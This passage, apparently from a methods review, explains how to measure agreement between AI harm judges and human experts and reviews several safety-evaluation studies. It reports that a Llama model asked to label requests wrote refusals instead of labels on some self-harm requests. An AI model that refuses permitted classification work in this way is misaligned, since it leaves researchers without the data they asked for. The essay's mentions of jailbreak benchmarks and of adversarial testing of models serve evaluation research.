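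The researchers acknowledge that the panel's grades also reflect how specialists at academic medical centres practise. About half of the 101 physicians worked elsewhere, including in community hospitals and private practice, where some tests and referrals may be harder to arrange. A lower score could mean that a generalist gave unsafe advice, or advice that was reasonable for a different setting. The result therefore supports claims about generalists answering specialist questions, not about physicians in general.

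The automated grader appears consistent enough for its task. Its kappa with physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 between physicians, a difference too small to show that the grader is better. The figure also doesn't show whether the grader applies the same standard to plans by physicians and by models. Krumdick and colleagues found that AI judges accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. Physicians could check for a similar bias by scoring a sample of both kinds of plan without knowing who wrote them.

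The same ratings could support a real test of harm grading. The researchers could ask AI judges and physicians outside the panel to grade the harm of each listed action in the private cases, then compare their grades with the panel's. But they would need a different rule for combining the panel's ratings. If the panel members were like the three experts in the earlier example, who each recognised 80% of severe answers, the unanimity rule would make a perfect grader appear to exaggerate the harm of almost half the severe actions.

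## Measuring agreement on harm grades

After the AI judge and the pharmacists have graded the answers, the team reduces thousands of grades to a few numbers, usually Cohen's kappa, weighted kappa or mean absolute error. On each of these measures, a grader that misses severe harm can score nearly the same as one that catches it.

### Kappa when harm is rare

Cohen's kappa is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the graders' raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

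Suppose two graders each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful, but only two of those answers are the same. Each flags eight that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 16 answers and agree on 84. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Of the 84 answers they agree on, 82 are ones that neither flagged. A third grader who never flagged anything would agree with each of them on 90 answers, more than they agree on with each other, but would have a kappa of zero with both.

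Kappa is the better warning here, but it depends on how common harm is as well as how good the graders are. Suppose a judge labels 90% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones correctly. Against a perfect reference, its kappa is 0.80 if half the answers are harmful and 0.43 if only 5% are. Kappas from test sets with different shares of harmful answers are therefore not comparable.

Kappa also becomes unstable when almost every item has the same label. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports this problem on scales where both annotators gave nearly every item a 4 or 5. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for the same reason and reports two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. With two labels, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the observed agreement.

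PABAK and AC1 have the same fault as raw agreement when the rare label is the one that matters. The two graders who share two of their ten flags get a PABAK of 0.68 and an AC1 of 0.80, while the grader who flags nothing scores higher, at 0.80 and 0.89. Reporting kappa with the counts behind it is safer. In this example, both graders flagged two answers, each flagged eight alone, and neither flagged the other 82.

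### Ordered grades

Cohen's kappa treats "severe" against "none" as no worse than "severe" against "moderate". Weighted kappa, which Cohen proposed in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses:

κw = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

oᵢⱼ is the share of answers that one grader puts at level i and the other at level j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. Linear weights use the number of steps between the two grades, and quadratic weights use the square of that number. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses quadratic weights because they penalise large discrepancies progressively more. With these weights, grading a severe answer "none" on the four-level harm scale adds the same penalty as nine one-step errors.

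The choice of weights can change how strong the agreement appears. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters placed seven items on a four-point scale, agreeing on five and differing by one step on two. Kappa was 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. One more match would have raised the quadratic figure to 0.87. The raters' instructions had specified quadratic weights in advance, which prevents anyone from picking the most flattering figure afterwards. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that quadratic weighted kappa, like unweighted kappa, is sensitive to how common each grade is.

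Mean absolute error is easier to interpret. It is (1/n) Σ |gᵢ − rᵢ|, where gᵢ is the grader's grade for answer i and rᵢ is the reference grade, counted from 0 for "none" to 3 for "severe". An error of 0.2 means the grader is off by one step per five answers on average. The measure treats the step from moderate to severe as no larger than the step from none to mild.

Mean absolute error does not correct for chance agreement, so it can be low when most answers are harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are severe and the rest are harmless. A judge that grades everything "none" has an error of 0.09. A judge that grades all 30 severe answers correctly but grades 100 harmless ones "mild" has a higher error, 0.10, even though the first judge detects no harm. Weighted kappa reveals the first judge's failure, because a judge that always gives the same grade scores zero.

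### Under-grading and over-grading

None of these measures records the direction of an error. In the earlier example with six answers, the AI judge and annotator B each differed from the panel once, by one step, so their absolute errors are equal. But B understated the harm by grading a moderate answer "mild", while the judge overstated it by grading a mild answer "moderate".

The difference matters more in a larger test. Suppose the panel grades 100 answers as 40 none, 30 mild, 20 moderate and 10 severe. Two graders each match the panel on 80 answers. The first grades the other 20 one step too high (six none, six mild and eight moderate), while the second grades its other 20 one step too low (eight mild, six moderate and six severe).

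| Measure | Errs upward | Errs downward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Answers graded too low | 0 | 20 |
| Answers graded too high | 20 | 0 |
| Severe answers graded "severe" | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second grader misses six of the ten severe answers, yet the first four rows barely distinguish the two graders. Absolute error adds upward and downward errors together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Averaging the signed errors would separate these two graders, at +0.20 and −0.20, but a grader who made ten errors in each direction would average zero, the same as a perfect grader. The team therefore needs separate rates for under-grading and over-grading.

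The under-grading rate also doesn't show how severe the under-graded answers were. A third grader who lowered 20 answers, all of them mild or moderate, would have the same rate as the second but miss no severe harm. Recall on severe items, the share of severe answers that the grader also calls severe, distinguishes the two. A grader could get perfect recall by calling everything severe, so recall has to appear alongside the over-grading rate. Listing the grades given to the missed severe answers also helps, since a clinic might still review an answer graded "moderate" but ignore one graded "none".

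The choice of denominator also matters, because nobody can under-grade a harmless answer or over-grade a severe one. The second grader lowered 20% of all the answers but 33% of the 60 that could have been graded lower. Adding 900 easy, harmless answers would reduce the first figure to 2% and leave the second at 33%.

Some studies also report how often two grades are within one step of each other. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) does so because scores in its data cluster near the mean, which makes weighted kappa misleading. Agreement within one step can be much higher than alpha. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), pairs of experts rating six counselling sessions were within one step of each other 94% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.24, which the paper attributes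 to the sessions' narrow range of quality. Agreement within one step is far too generous for a four-level harm scale, since both graders in the table would score 100%.

A high coefficient doesn't make a judge safe for comparing chatbots. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that judges with high weighted kappa could still far too often make equally good systems appear to differ.

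### Ranking and calibration

A grader can rank answers in roughly the right order but still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its grades don't match the level of the reference grades. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both ranking and calibration in an AI judge that scores how language models handle dangerous requests about chemistry and biology.

Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 items for each of two tasks on a scale from 0 to 100, without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. In one task, they scored how well a model resisted repeated attempts to extract dangerous help, so a high score meant a safer model. In the other, they scored how usable the dangerous content in a response was, so a high score meant more harm.

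| | Defence (high = safer) | Harm (high = more harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation among experts | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Judge's rank correlation with expert mean | 0.777 | 0.627 |
| Judge's intraclass correlation with expert mean | 0.508 | 0.506 |
| Judge's average score minus experts' | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Median gap, items most experts called safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Median gap, borderline items | +33.2 | +25.5 |
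| Median gap, unsafe items | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The judge's ranking is useful but far from exact. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these rank correlations mean that the judge orders about 79% of pairs the same way as the experts for defence and 72% for harm, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 50 items, the correlation for harm could plausibly be from 0.38 to 0.79. The intraclass correlations are lower partly because the version used here counts a constant difference in scores as disagreement, which rank correlations ignore.

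On average, the judge scored higher than the experts in both tasks, which made models look safer on defence and responses look more dangerous on harm. It inflated low scores most in both tasks. Low defence scores mark dangerous failures, so its worst errors on that task fell on the unsafe items. Its worst errors on harm were false alarms, because low harm scores mark harmless responses.

Subtracting the average gap of 23.8 points from every defence score wouldn't fix the scores, because the typical safe item would end up about 20 points below the experts' score and the typical unsafe item would still be about 22 points above it. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A team could similarly use such a judge to decide which answers a pharmacist should read first, but not to count severe answers or to block every answer above a fixed score. The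 judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current judges.

### Whether expert agreement limits the judge

Contrary to another claim by Jin and colleagues, a judge can sometimes agree with the expert consensus more closely than the experts agree with one another. This is because averaging, like a majority vote, removes some individual errors.

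Suppose, in line with the reported reliability of 0.853, that real differences between the responses account for 85.3% of the variation in one expert's harm scores and the expert's own errors account for the other 14.7%. Averaging three experts' scores leaves the variation from real differences unchanged but cuts the error variation to a third, from 14.7 parts to 4.9. Real differences then account for 85.3 of the remaining 90.2 parts, so the average has a reliability of 0.946.

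The Spearman–Brown formula leads to the same result. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the reliability of K raters is Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one rater. For three experts, this gives 3 × 0.853 / (1 + 2 × 0.853).

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives how closely a machine grader's scores could correlate with the experts' average. A model that predicted every true score without error would reach the square root of the average's reliability (0.946), or 0.97. A model with errors as large as one expert's would reach the square root of 0.853 × 0.946, or 0.90. Both exceed the supposed limit of 0.853. For defence, the corresponding figures are 0.98 and 0.94, against a supposed limit of 0.912.

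Uto checked the formulas with simulated essay scores. In the noisiest condition, two simulated raters had a weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other, but a model given the true scores reached 0.80 against the raters' average.

Real ratings show the same pattern. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) used recordings of English learners that about 80 trained people had each rated for fluency. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.393 on average. An automated scorer correlated with the average of all the raters at 0.818, against a theoretical maximum of 0.99. Uehara calculates a single rater's correlation with that average in two ways, getting 0.621 in one and a median of 0.73 in the other, and the scorer exceeds both. Uehara works for the company Aflo Technologies, and the result needs independent confirmation, but the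 low agreement between pairs of raters clearly didn't limit the scorer's correlation with the average to the same level.

The figure of 0.97 assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated to one another and to the true score, and that the experts are about equally reliable. The "true score" is the average that a very large pool of similar experts would give. If the experts all share a misconception, a judge that avoids it will correlate with their average less well than the formula predicts. The formula applies to ordinary correlation, so it gives only an approximate limit for the rank correlations in the study. One expert was stricter than the other two, which lowers the reported reliability but affects correlations much less, so the true limit may be slightly higher. The sample was small, but if reliability were 0.76, the bottom of the reported range, the limit would still be 0.95.

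Dividing the observed correlation by the limit corrects for noise in the experts' grades and shows how much of the judge's shortfall that noise can explain. The correlation rises only from 0.627 to about 0.64 for harm (0.627 / 0.97) and from 0.777 to 0.79 for defence, so unreliable experts are not the reason the judge ranked the items differently.

A model can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other and still judge poorly. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, compared experts with language models trained on experts' ratings of mathematics lessons. For ratings of teachers' explanations, the correlation was 0.27 between two humans and 0.46 between a model and a human. Yet Hardy estimated that lasting differences between teachers accounted for 15% of the variation in the humans' ratings and none of the variation in the models' ratings. Hardy suggests that the models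 had learned speech patterns that accompany high ratings but aren't specific to good explanations. A harm judge could likewise agree with experts because it had learned that they tend to give low harm grades to long answers with disclaimers.

Hardy also corrected correlations for unreliability in both sets of scores, dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The correction is large when reliabilities are this low. It raised the correlation between human raters to 1.0 on all four of the study's main items, but Hardy warns that a corrected correlation of 1.0 doesn't imply perfect agreement.

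### Correcting for an imperfect reference

For yes/no labels, the team can estimate how much mistakes in the reference have lowered everyone's score. Suppose the reference is right with probability r, a grader is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. As in the earlier examples, the grader's expected score is ar + (1 − a)(1 − r), which equals (1 − r) + (2r − 1)a.

The term 1 − r is the same for every grader, so it cancels when the team compares two of them. The gap between their scores is the gap between their true accuracies multiplied by 2r − 1. If the reference is 95% right, a judge with 90% accuracy scores 86.0% and pharmacists with 85% accuracy score 81.5%, so their true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4.5. With a reference that is 80% right, it would shrink to 3 points.

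To recover the true gap, the team divides the observed gap by 2r − 1. It has to divide the margin of error by the same amount, so the correction can't make an inconclusive difference significant. The result depends on the estimate of r. In the earlier check, the panel's estimated error rate was 4.6%, with a plausible range of 3% to 9%. Across that range, an observed gap of 4.5 points corresponds to a true gap of 4.8 to 5.5 points.

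When harm is rare, errors in the reference lower a judge's measured recall much more than its measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are harmful, and the reference labels 95% of the harmful answers and 95% of the harmless ones correctly. It then labels 190 answers harmful, of which 95 are actually harmless. A perfect judge matches the reference on 95% of all answers, but its measured recall is 50% because it flags 95 of those 190.

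*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) gives a correction that uses two error rates instead of one. The paper applies it to labels of "correct" and "incorrect", but the algebra is the same for harm. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the reference labels harmful, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. If the reference labels h of n answers harmful, the true number of harmful answers is (h − f × n) / (s − f). In the example, this is (190 − 0.05 × 2,000) / 0.9, which is 100.

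A similar formula gives the number of harmful answers that the judge caught. If the judge and the reference both flag A answers and the judge alone flags B, the number is ((1 − f)A − fB) / (s − f). The perfect judge flags 95 answers along with the reference and 5 alone, so the result is (0.95 × 95 − 0.05 × 5) / 0.9, or 100, and its corrected recall is 100%.

The two rates also matter when the reference misses harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of harmful answers and 99% of harmless ones. In a test of 1,000 answers, one judge wrongly passes 50 harmful answers, and another wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. Both are 95% accurate, but the first matches the reference on about 30 fewer answers than a perfect judge would, and the second on about 49 fewer. The judge that misses harm therefore scores almost two percentage points higher, and dividing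 both scores by 2r − 1 wouldn't remove the difference.

Neither correction works if the grader and the reference tend to make the same mistakes. The judge in the earlier example was right on 80% of answers but scored 85% because it shared all the panel's errors. With r = 0.95, the formula would raise its estimated accuracy to 89%, further from the true 80%. Ambiguous answers can cause the same problem even if the judge hasn't copied the panel, because they mislead both.

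*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this effect with language models as the reference. Each reference model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, since a correction may suit one model better than the other. The same could happen in the pharmacists' test if the pharmacists trained with members of the panel and shared more of the panel's habits than the AI judge did.

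The correction also fails if nobody knows the reference's error rates. Choi and colleagues note that true accuracy generally can't be determined from one imperfect label per item without further assumptions or repeated labels. If a judge scores 97% against a reference that is supposedly 95% right, its corrected accuracy is 102%, which is impossible. Chance could produce this in a small sample, but otherwise the estimate of r is wrong or the errors aren't independent.

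The team can check whether the judge's mistakes are independent of the panel's by using the answers that the second group of experts regraded. Those experts found 32 errors in the panel's grades. If all 32 are still errors after the grades are converted to yes/no labels, a judge with 80% accuracy and independent mistakes should repeat about six of them. If the judge repeats 20, the team shouldn't use the correction and should instead score the judge against the regraded answers, weighted to represent the full set.

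## What comparisons on safety judgements have found

Published studies comparing AI judges with people on safety questions rarely use a reference from outside the group being compared. Most compare the judge's answers with those of individual annotators or with the annotators' consensus, and these two designs support different claims.

### One grader against another

*EUDAIMONIA* tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. Its nine rules forbid behaviour such as flattering the user, claiming to have a body or a daily routine, and failing to tell someone who treats the chatbot as a person that it is an AI. The AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a reply breaks a given rule.

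In the check of 90 replies described earlier, the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the two annotators of each reply agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The judge contradicted both annotators on seven replies. This number follows from the percentages because the labels are yes or no, so when the annotators split, as they did on 10 replies, the judge had to match exactly one of them. Those replies account for 10 of its 156 matches in 180 comparisons, and the other 146 come from 73 of the 80 replies on which the annotators agreed.

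The researchers repeated the check on 180 new replies, 20 for each rule. The annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.73), and the judge agreed with them 82.2% of the time (kappa 0.65). This time the judge contradicted both annotators on 20 of the 156 replies they agreed about. Given the sample size, the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from zero to about ten percentage points below the annotators' rate.

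The judge, Claude, did worst on flattery and on deference, which means going along with a user's mistaken claims. The annotators agreed about flattery on 18 of 20 replies, and Claude contradicted them on five of those 18. The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, and each contradicted the annotators on six. On emotional expression, Claude agreed with the annotators more often (92.5%) than they agreed with each other (85%). Twenty replies per rule are too few to trust any one of these figures, but all three models had trouble deciding when praise is excessive.

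Some of Claude's lead over the other two models could come from instructions fitted to it. The researchers revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, and the annotators came from their research group. GPT-5.4 and Gemini received the same wording and agreed with the annotators 71.7% and 79.4% of the time in the larger check.

The choice of judge hardly affected which chatbots ranked best. All three models scored the same replies from 26 chatbots, and their rankings correlated at 0.96 or higher. Grok 4.7 broke the fewest rules and GPT-6 Astra the second fewest under every judge. Violation rates varied far more between judges. GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of the relevant replies for tactics that prolong a conversation, while Claude flagged 49.3%. A developer could therefore use any of the three to choose between chatbots, but a violation rate means little unless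 the reader knows which judge produced it. All three judges are language models, so their agreement on the ranking wouldn't rule out a misjudgement they share.

The results support the conclusion that Claude applies one group's rules nearly as consistently as members of that group do. The researchers don't claim that a single violation harms anyone.

### Claims that rest on a consensus

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language-model pipeline to read reports of incidents involving AI and rate each incident on 13 types of harm, using five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the pipeline agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. MIT gives no figures for this comparison and says the validation article is still forthcoming.

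This kind of comparison favours the pipeline, as the earlier yes/no example showed. The size of the advantage depends on how many experts formed the consensus and how they reached it.

The scale could also give a poor pipeline high raw agreement. An incident that caused no reported harm of a given type counts as negligible for that type. If a typical incident involved two of the 13 types, a pipeline that rated everything negligible would match a correct reference on 11 of 13 ratings, or 85%. The article will therefore need to report agreement on the serious levels separately. It should also use incidents that played no part in development, since the developers have used spot-checks of misclassified incidents to improve the pipeline.

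The VERA-MH validation makes the same kind of comparison and reports an alpha of 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority label, and 0.77 among the clinicians. If mistakes were independent and there were two equally common labels, a fourth clinician as reliable as the others would have an alpha of about 0.86 against that majority. The real figure is likely to be lower, because VERA-MH has four labels and clinicians probably find the same conversations hard, but an alpha of 0.81 still doesn't show that the judge is as reliable as a clinician.

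The clinicians weren't equally consistent. One psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists rated each conversation. Bentley and colleagues report that when the three split two to one, the psychologist was the dissenter in only 7 of 113 cases, compared with about 38 if all three had been equally consistent. The counts imply that the psychologist agreed with each colleague on 86% of ratings, while the two colleagues agreed with each other on 76%. An AI judge could be as consistent as the average clinician in the study and still be much less consistent than the psychologists.

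In the same counts, the psychologist's rating matches the majority rating 443 times out of 450, so using it as a second reference adds little.

Early tests of the VERA-MH judge show that agreement figures can be misleading. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the judge matched clinicians' ratings in 41% to 60% of conversations, depending on the dimension, while clinicians matched one another in only 36% to 48%. Yet the judge was far too lenient. It rated the chatbot's behaviour "best practice" 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the clinicians, and never used the worst rating, "actively damaging", which the clinicians chose 7% of the time.

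The developers have since revised the scoring rules. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the benchmark, narrower questions and a step-by-step structure helped raise agreement between judges and clinicians to at least 0.77. Different judge models agree with one another at 0.78, and the paper concludes that their outputs can generally be trusted in this context. Agreement between models shows that the rating depends little on which one a developer picks, but several models could be lenient in the same way. A better test of the revision is how often the current judge gives a conversation a milder rating than the clinicians did. Bentley and colleagues caution that their results apply to an earlier version, and they call for external validation of later ones.

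### Two experts and 100 counselling dialogues

*MHSafeEval* uses simulated clients to push AI counsellors into harmful replies, and GPT-4o mini judges the results. To check the judge, two experts independently marked 100 dialogues as harmful or not harmful without seeing its verdicts. The researchers dropped neutral verdicts, which left 91 dialogues for expert A, 90 for expert B and 86 for the two combined.

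The combined reference must include some cases that count as not harmful, although the paper describes it as the cases that both experts called harmful. If every case were harmful, all of the judge's "harmful" verdicts would be correct, but the paper reports that only 78.7% were. The published percentages fit a set of 62 cases that both experts called harmful and 24 that count as not harmful. On at least 16 of those 24, one expert had said "harmful".

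The percentages also make it possible to work out how a judge that always answered "harmful" would have done.

| Reference | Cases | Harmful cases | Agreement, GPT-4o mini | Agreement, always "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 91 | 82 | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| Expert B | 90 | 67 | 80.0% | 74.4% |
| Both experts combined | 86 | 62 | 77.9% | 72.1% |

Against expert A, GPT-4o mini did worse than a judge that ignores the dialogue. The paper emphasises that the model found between 91.5% and 95.2% of the harmful cases, but always answering "harmful" would find all of them. The model was much worse at recognising acceptable counselling, calling 16 of the 24 "not harmful" cases harmful. In at least eight of those 16, one expert agreed with it, so some of its apparent false alarms come from the rule for combining the experts' verdicts.

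The counts imply that the two experts agreed with each other between 72% and 81% of the time. GPT-4o mini therefore agreed with each expert at least about as often as they agreed with each other. Most of the dialogues were harmful, so this isn't strong evidence of good judgement. The experts' kappa was at most about 0.41, which made them an unreliable reference.

Leaving a client's false belief uncorrected was one of the types of harm the experts agreed on least. In the paper's example, a client doubts that overdoses are dangerous, and the counsellor asks what makes them feel that way. The paper treats this reply as harmful because it leaves a dangerous belief uncorrected. But a clinician might defend it as a way to find out whether the client is planning an overdose, provided the counsellor then corrects the belief. The paper suggests that trained clinicians can overlook such harms, but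 the experts' disagreement could equally mean that both judgements are reasonable.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reassess nearly 3,000 replies from the counselling models, and it agreed with GPT-4o mini on about 53% of them. They attribute the disagreement to real differences in how the counselling models behaved, but that doesn't explain why two judges reached different verdicts on the same reply. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of judges agreed on 74% to 86% of verdicts.

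### From choosing a judge to checking its failures

For several years, developers have chosen AI judges by how well they agree with the majority verdict of experts. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of attempts to get round a model's safety training, chose its judge this way. A judge that agrees with experts on one set of material may not agree with them on new material. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, cite work by Schwinn and colleagues showing that AI judges of harm can perform close to chance when adversarial testing changes the kind of text they see.

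Lyu and Rahmani's study classifies users' requests rather than grading harm. A Llama model labelled 200 requests by topic and by five features, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. The reference was the most common answer among six human raters. Lyu and Rahmani state that the model's kappa against this reference isn't directly comparable with the kappa among the raters, a caution that most of the other studies omit. They also say they used the raters' labels during development, so the requests aren't a held-out test set.

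On step-by-step instructions, the model's kappa was 0.46. It wrongly reported a request for steps 43 times and never missed one that the raters had identified. The kappas for topic are harder to interpret because the model could choose from ten topics and the raters from only four. In 30 of its 40 mismatches, the model chose a topic that wasn't on the raters' list.

The model gave a valid answer for 192 of the 200 requests (96%), but the most useful finding is that all eight failures were among the 22 requests marked as both harmful and about self-harm. In those eight cases, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of a label. A study that dropped the failures would have lost more than a third of its harmful self-harm requests while reporting a high completion rate. This result does not depend on the choice of reference, because the labels are missing whichever reference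 is used.

### References from a separate panel

In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) scored models and people against the same outside experts. They used the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a questionnaire for training mental health professionals. It contains 24 remarks by an imagined patient, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. For example, when the patient doubts that anyone cares whether they are alive, the clinician either observes that the patient sounds isolated or asks why they think no one cares.

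The test taker rates each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance from the ratings of a panel of suicide specialists, so lower is better, and the best possible score is 12.9. The questionnaire was published in 1997, and its developers recruited the panel.

McBain and colleagues gave three models the original instructions in mid-2024 and compared their scores with those of people in earlier studies. The table shows the models and some of the human groups.

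| Who took the test | SIRI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US master's-level counsellors, after training | 41.0 |
| US doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| US school staff, before training | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| US master's-level counsellors, before training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

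None of these people helped set the reference, so no human group's score is raised by agreement with its own answers. Claude scored better than every human group, but it led the trained counsellors by less than a tenth of a point per reply. The human scores come from studies in several countries between 1997 and 2020, and differences in language, training and professional practice could easily account for a gap that small. A stronger test would give the questionnaire to clinicians and models at the same time.

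The evidence that the models overrate replies is stronger than the evidence for how the models rank against each other. All three rated replies as more appropriate than the specialist panel did, by an average of 0.61 points for Claude, 0.73 for Gemini and 0.87 for ChatGPT. Overrating accounts for about 90% of Claude's total distance from the panel. Claude's ratings still correlated at 0.96 with the panel's, so this is another case where a model ranked replies well but was poorly calibrated.

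The human scores are totals, so they don't show whether counsellors, like these models, overrated the replies.

The panel was independent of everyone tested, but the questionnaire had been in print for 27 years, so its items or the specialists' ratings could have been in the models' training data. McBain and colleagues also had no information about how long the specialists had practised. The three models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

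In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave ChatGPT Health 60 patient cases from 21 specialties. They compared its advice on how soon to seek care with a consensus of physicians, who used guidelines from 56 medical societies. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the tool understated the urgency of more than half of the cases that required emergency care. It did well on obvious emergencies such as strokes, but often reassured users in more complicated cases, even when it had identified dangerous symptoms.

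The researchers ran 960 conversations using 16 versions of each of 60 cases, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care. The evidence is therefore closer in weight to 60 cases than to 960. The physicians' consensus was independent of the tool, so it is a fair reference for the tool's errors. The result alone can't show whether a single physician would have done better. Physicians are also most likely to disagree on the complicated cases, so the error rate on cases where they were unanimous would be more convincing.

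The study also found that the tool's suicide alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user explained how they intended to harm themselves. This finding hardly depends on the panel, because few clinicians would dispute that the user who explained how is in more danger.

### What a different reference would change

| Study | Judgement | Model | Source of the reference | Were the compared people part of it? | Effect of an independent reference |
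|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does a reply break a rule? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Individual annotators | Yes, but without a majority vote | Consistency result stands, accuracy is untested |
| MIT | Severity of 13 types of harm | Language-model pipeline | Expert consensus | Not stated | Claim of parity could fail |
| Bentley and colleagues | Safety of replies to people at risk of suicide | Four models, including GPT-5.2 | Majority of three clinicians | Yes | Claim of parity could fail |
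| *MHSafeEval* | Is counselling harmful? | GPT-4o mini | Two experts, separately and combined | Yes | Agreement and false alarms could both change |
| Lyu and Rahmani | Features of risky requests | Llama 3.3 70B | Most common answer of six raters | Yes | Kappas could change, missing labels would not |
| McBain and colleagues | Quality of replies to suicidal remarks | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Earlier panel of specialists | No | Already independent |
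| *Nature Medicine* study | Urgency of medical cases | ChatGPT Health | Physicians' consensus | No human scores reported | Under-grading probably stands, its exact rate could change |

The claims most at risk of being overturned compare a judge's agreement with a consensus to the agreement between individual experts. The available figures don't show whether a new panel would find the VERA-MH judge or the MIT pipeline better than the experts, equal to them or worse.

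Evidence about the direction of a model's errors is more robust, because it doesn't require a human score for comparison. Models were too lenient or too reassuring in the SIRI-2 ratings, the early VERA-MH tests and the triage study. But GPT-4o mini called 77 counselling dialogues harmful while expert B called 67 harmful, and the Llama model identified requests for instructions that the raters didn't. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of error on each task, because making every judge stricter won't reliably correct it.

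None of the seven studies gives an AI judge and a separate group of experts the same unpublished items and scores both against an outside panel. McBain and colleagues come closest, but they took their human scores from earlier work. *First, do NOHARM* tests medical advice rather than harm grading.

For chemical, biological and cyber harm, no published comparison appears to meet these conditions. The closest is Jin and colleagues' study of chemical and biological risks, but its three specialists supplied the reference and no other experts graded the same items. The researchers could ask a second group of specialists to score the 50 items in each task without seeing the existing scores, then measure how much the new specialists' scores and the AI judge's scores each differ from the original panel's. A cyber study would need both groups from the start, and its reference panel would have to grade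 the damage an attack could do, because it can be easy to verify that code works even when it would cause little harm.
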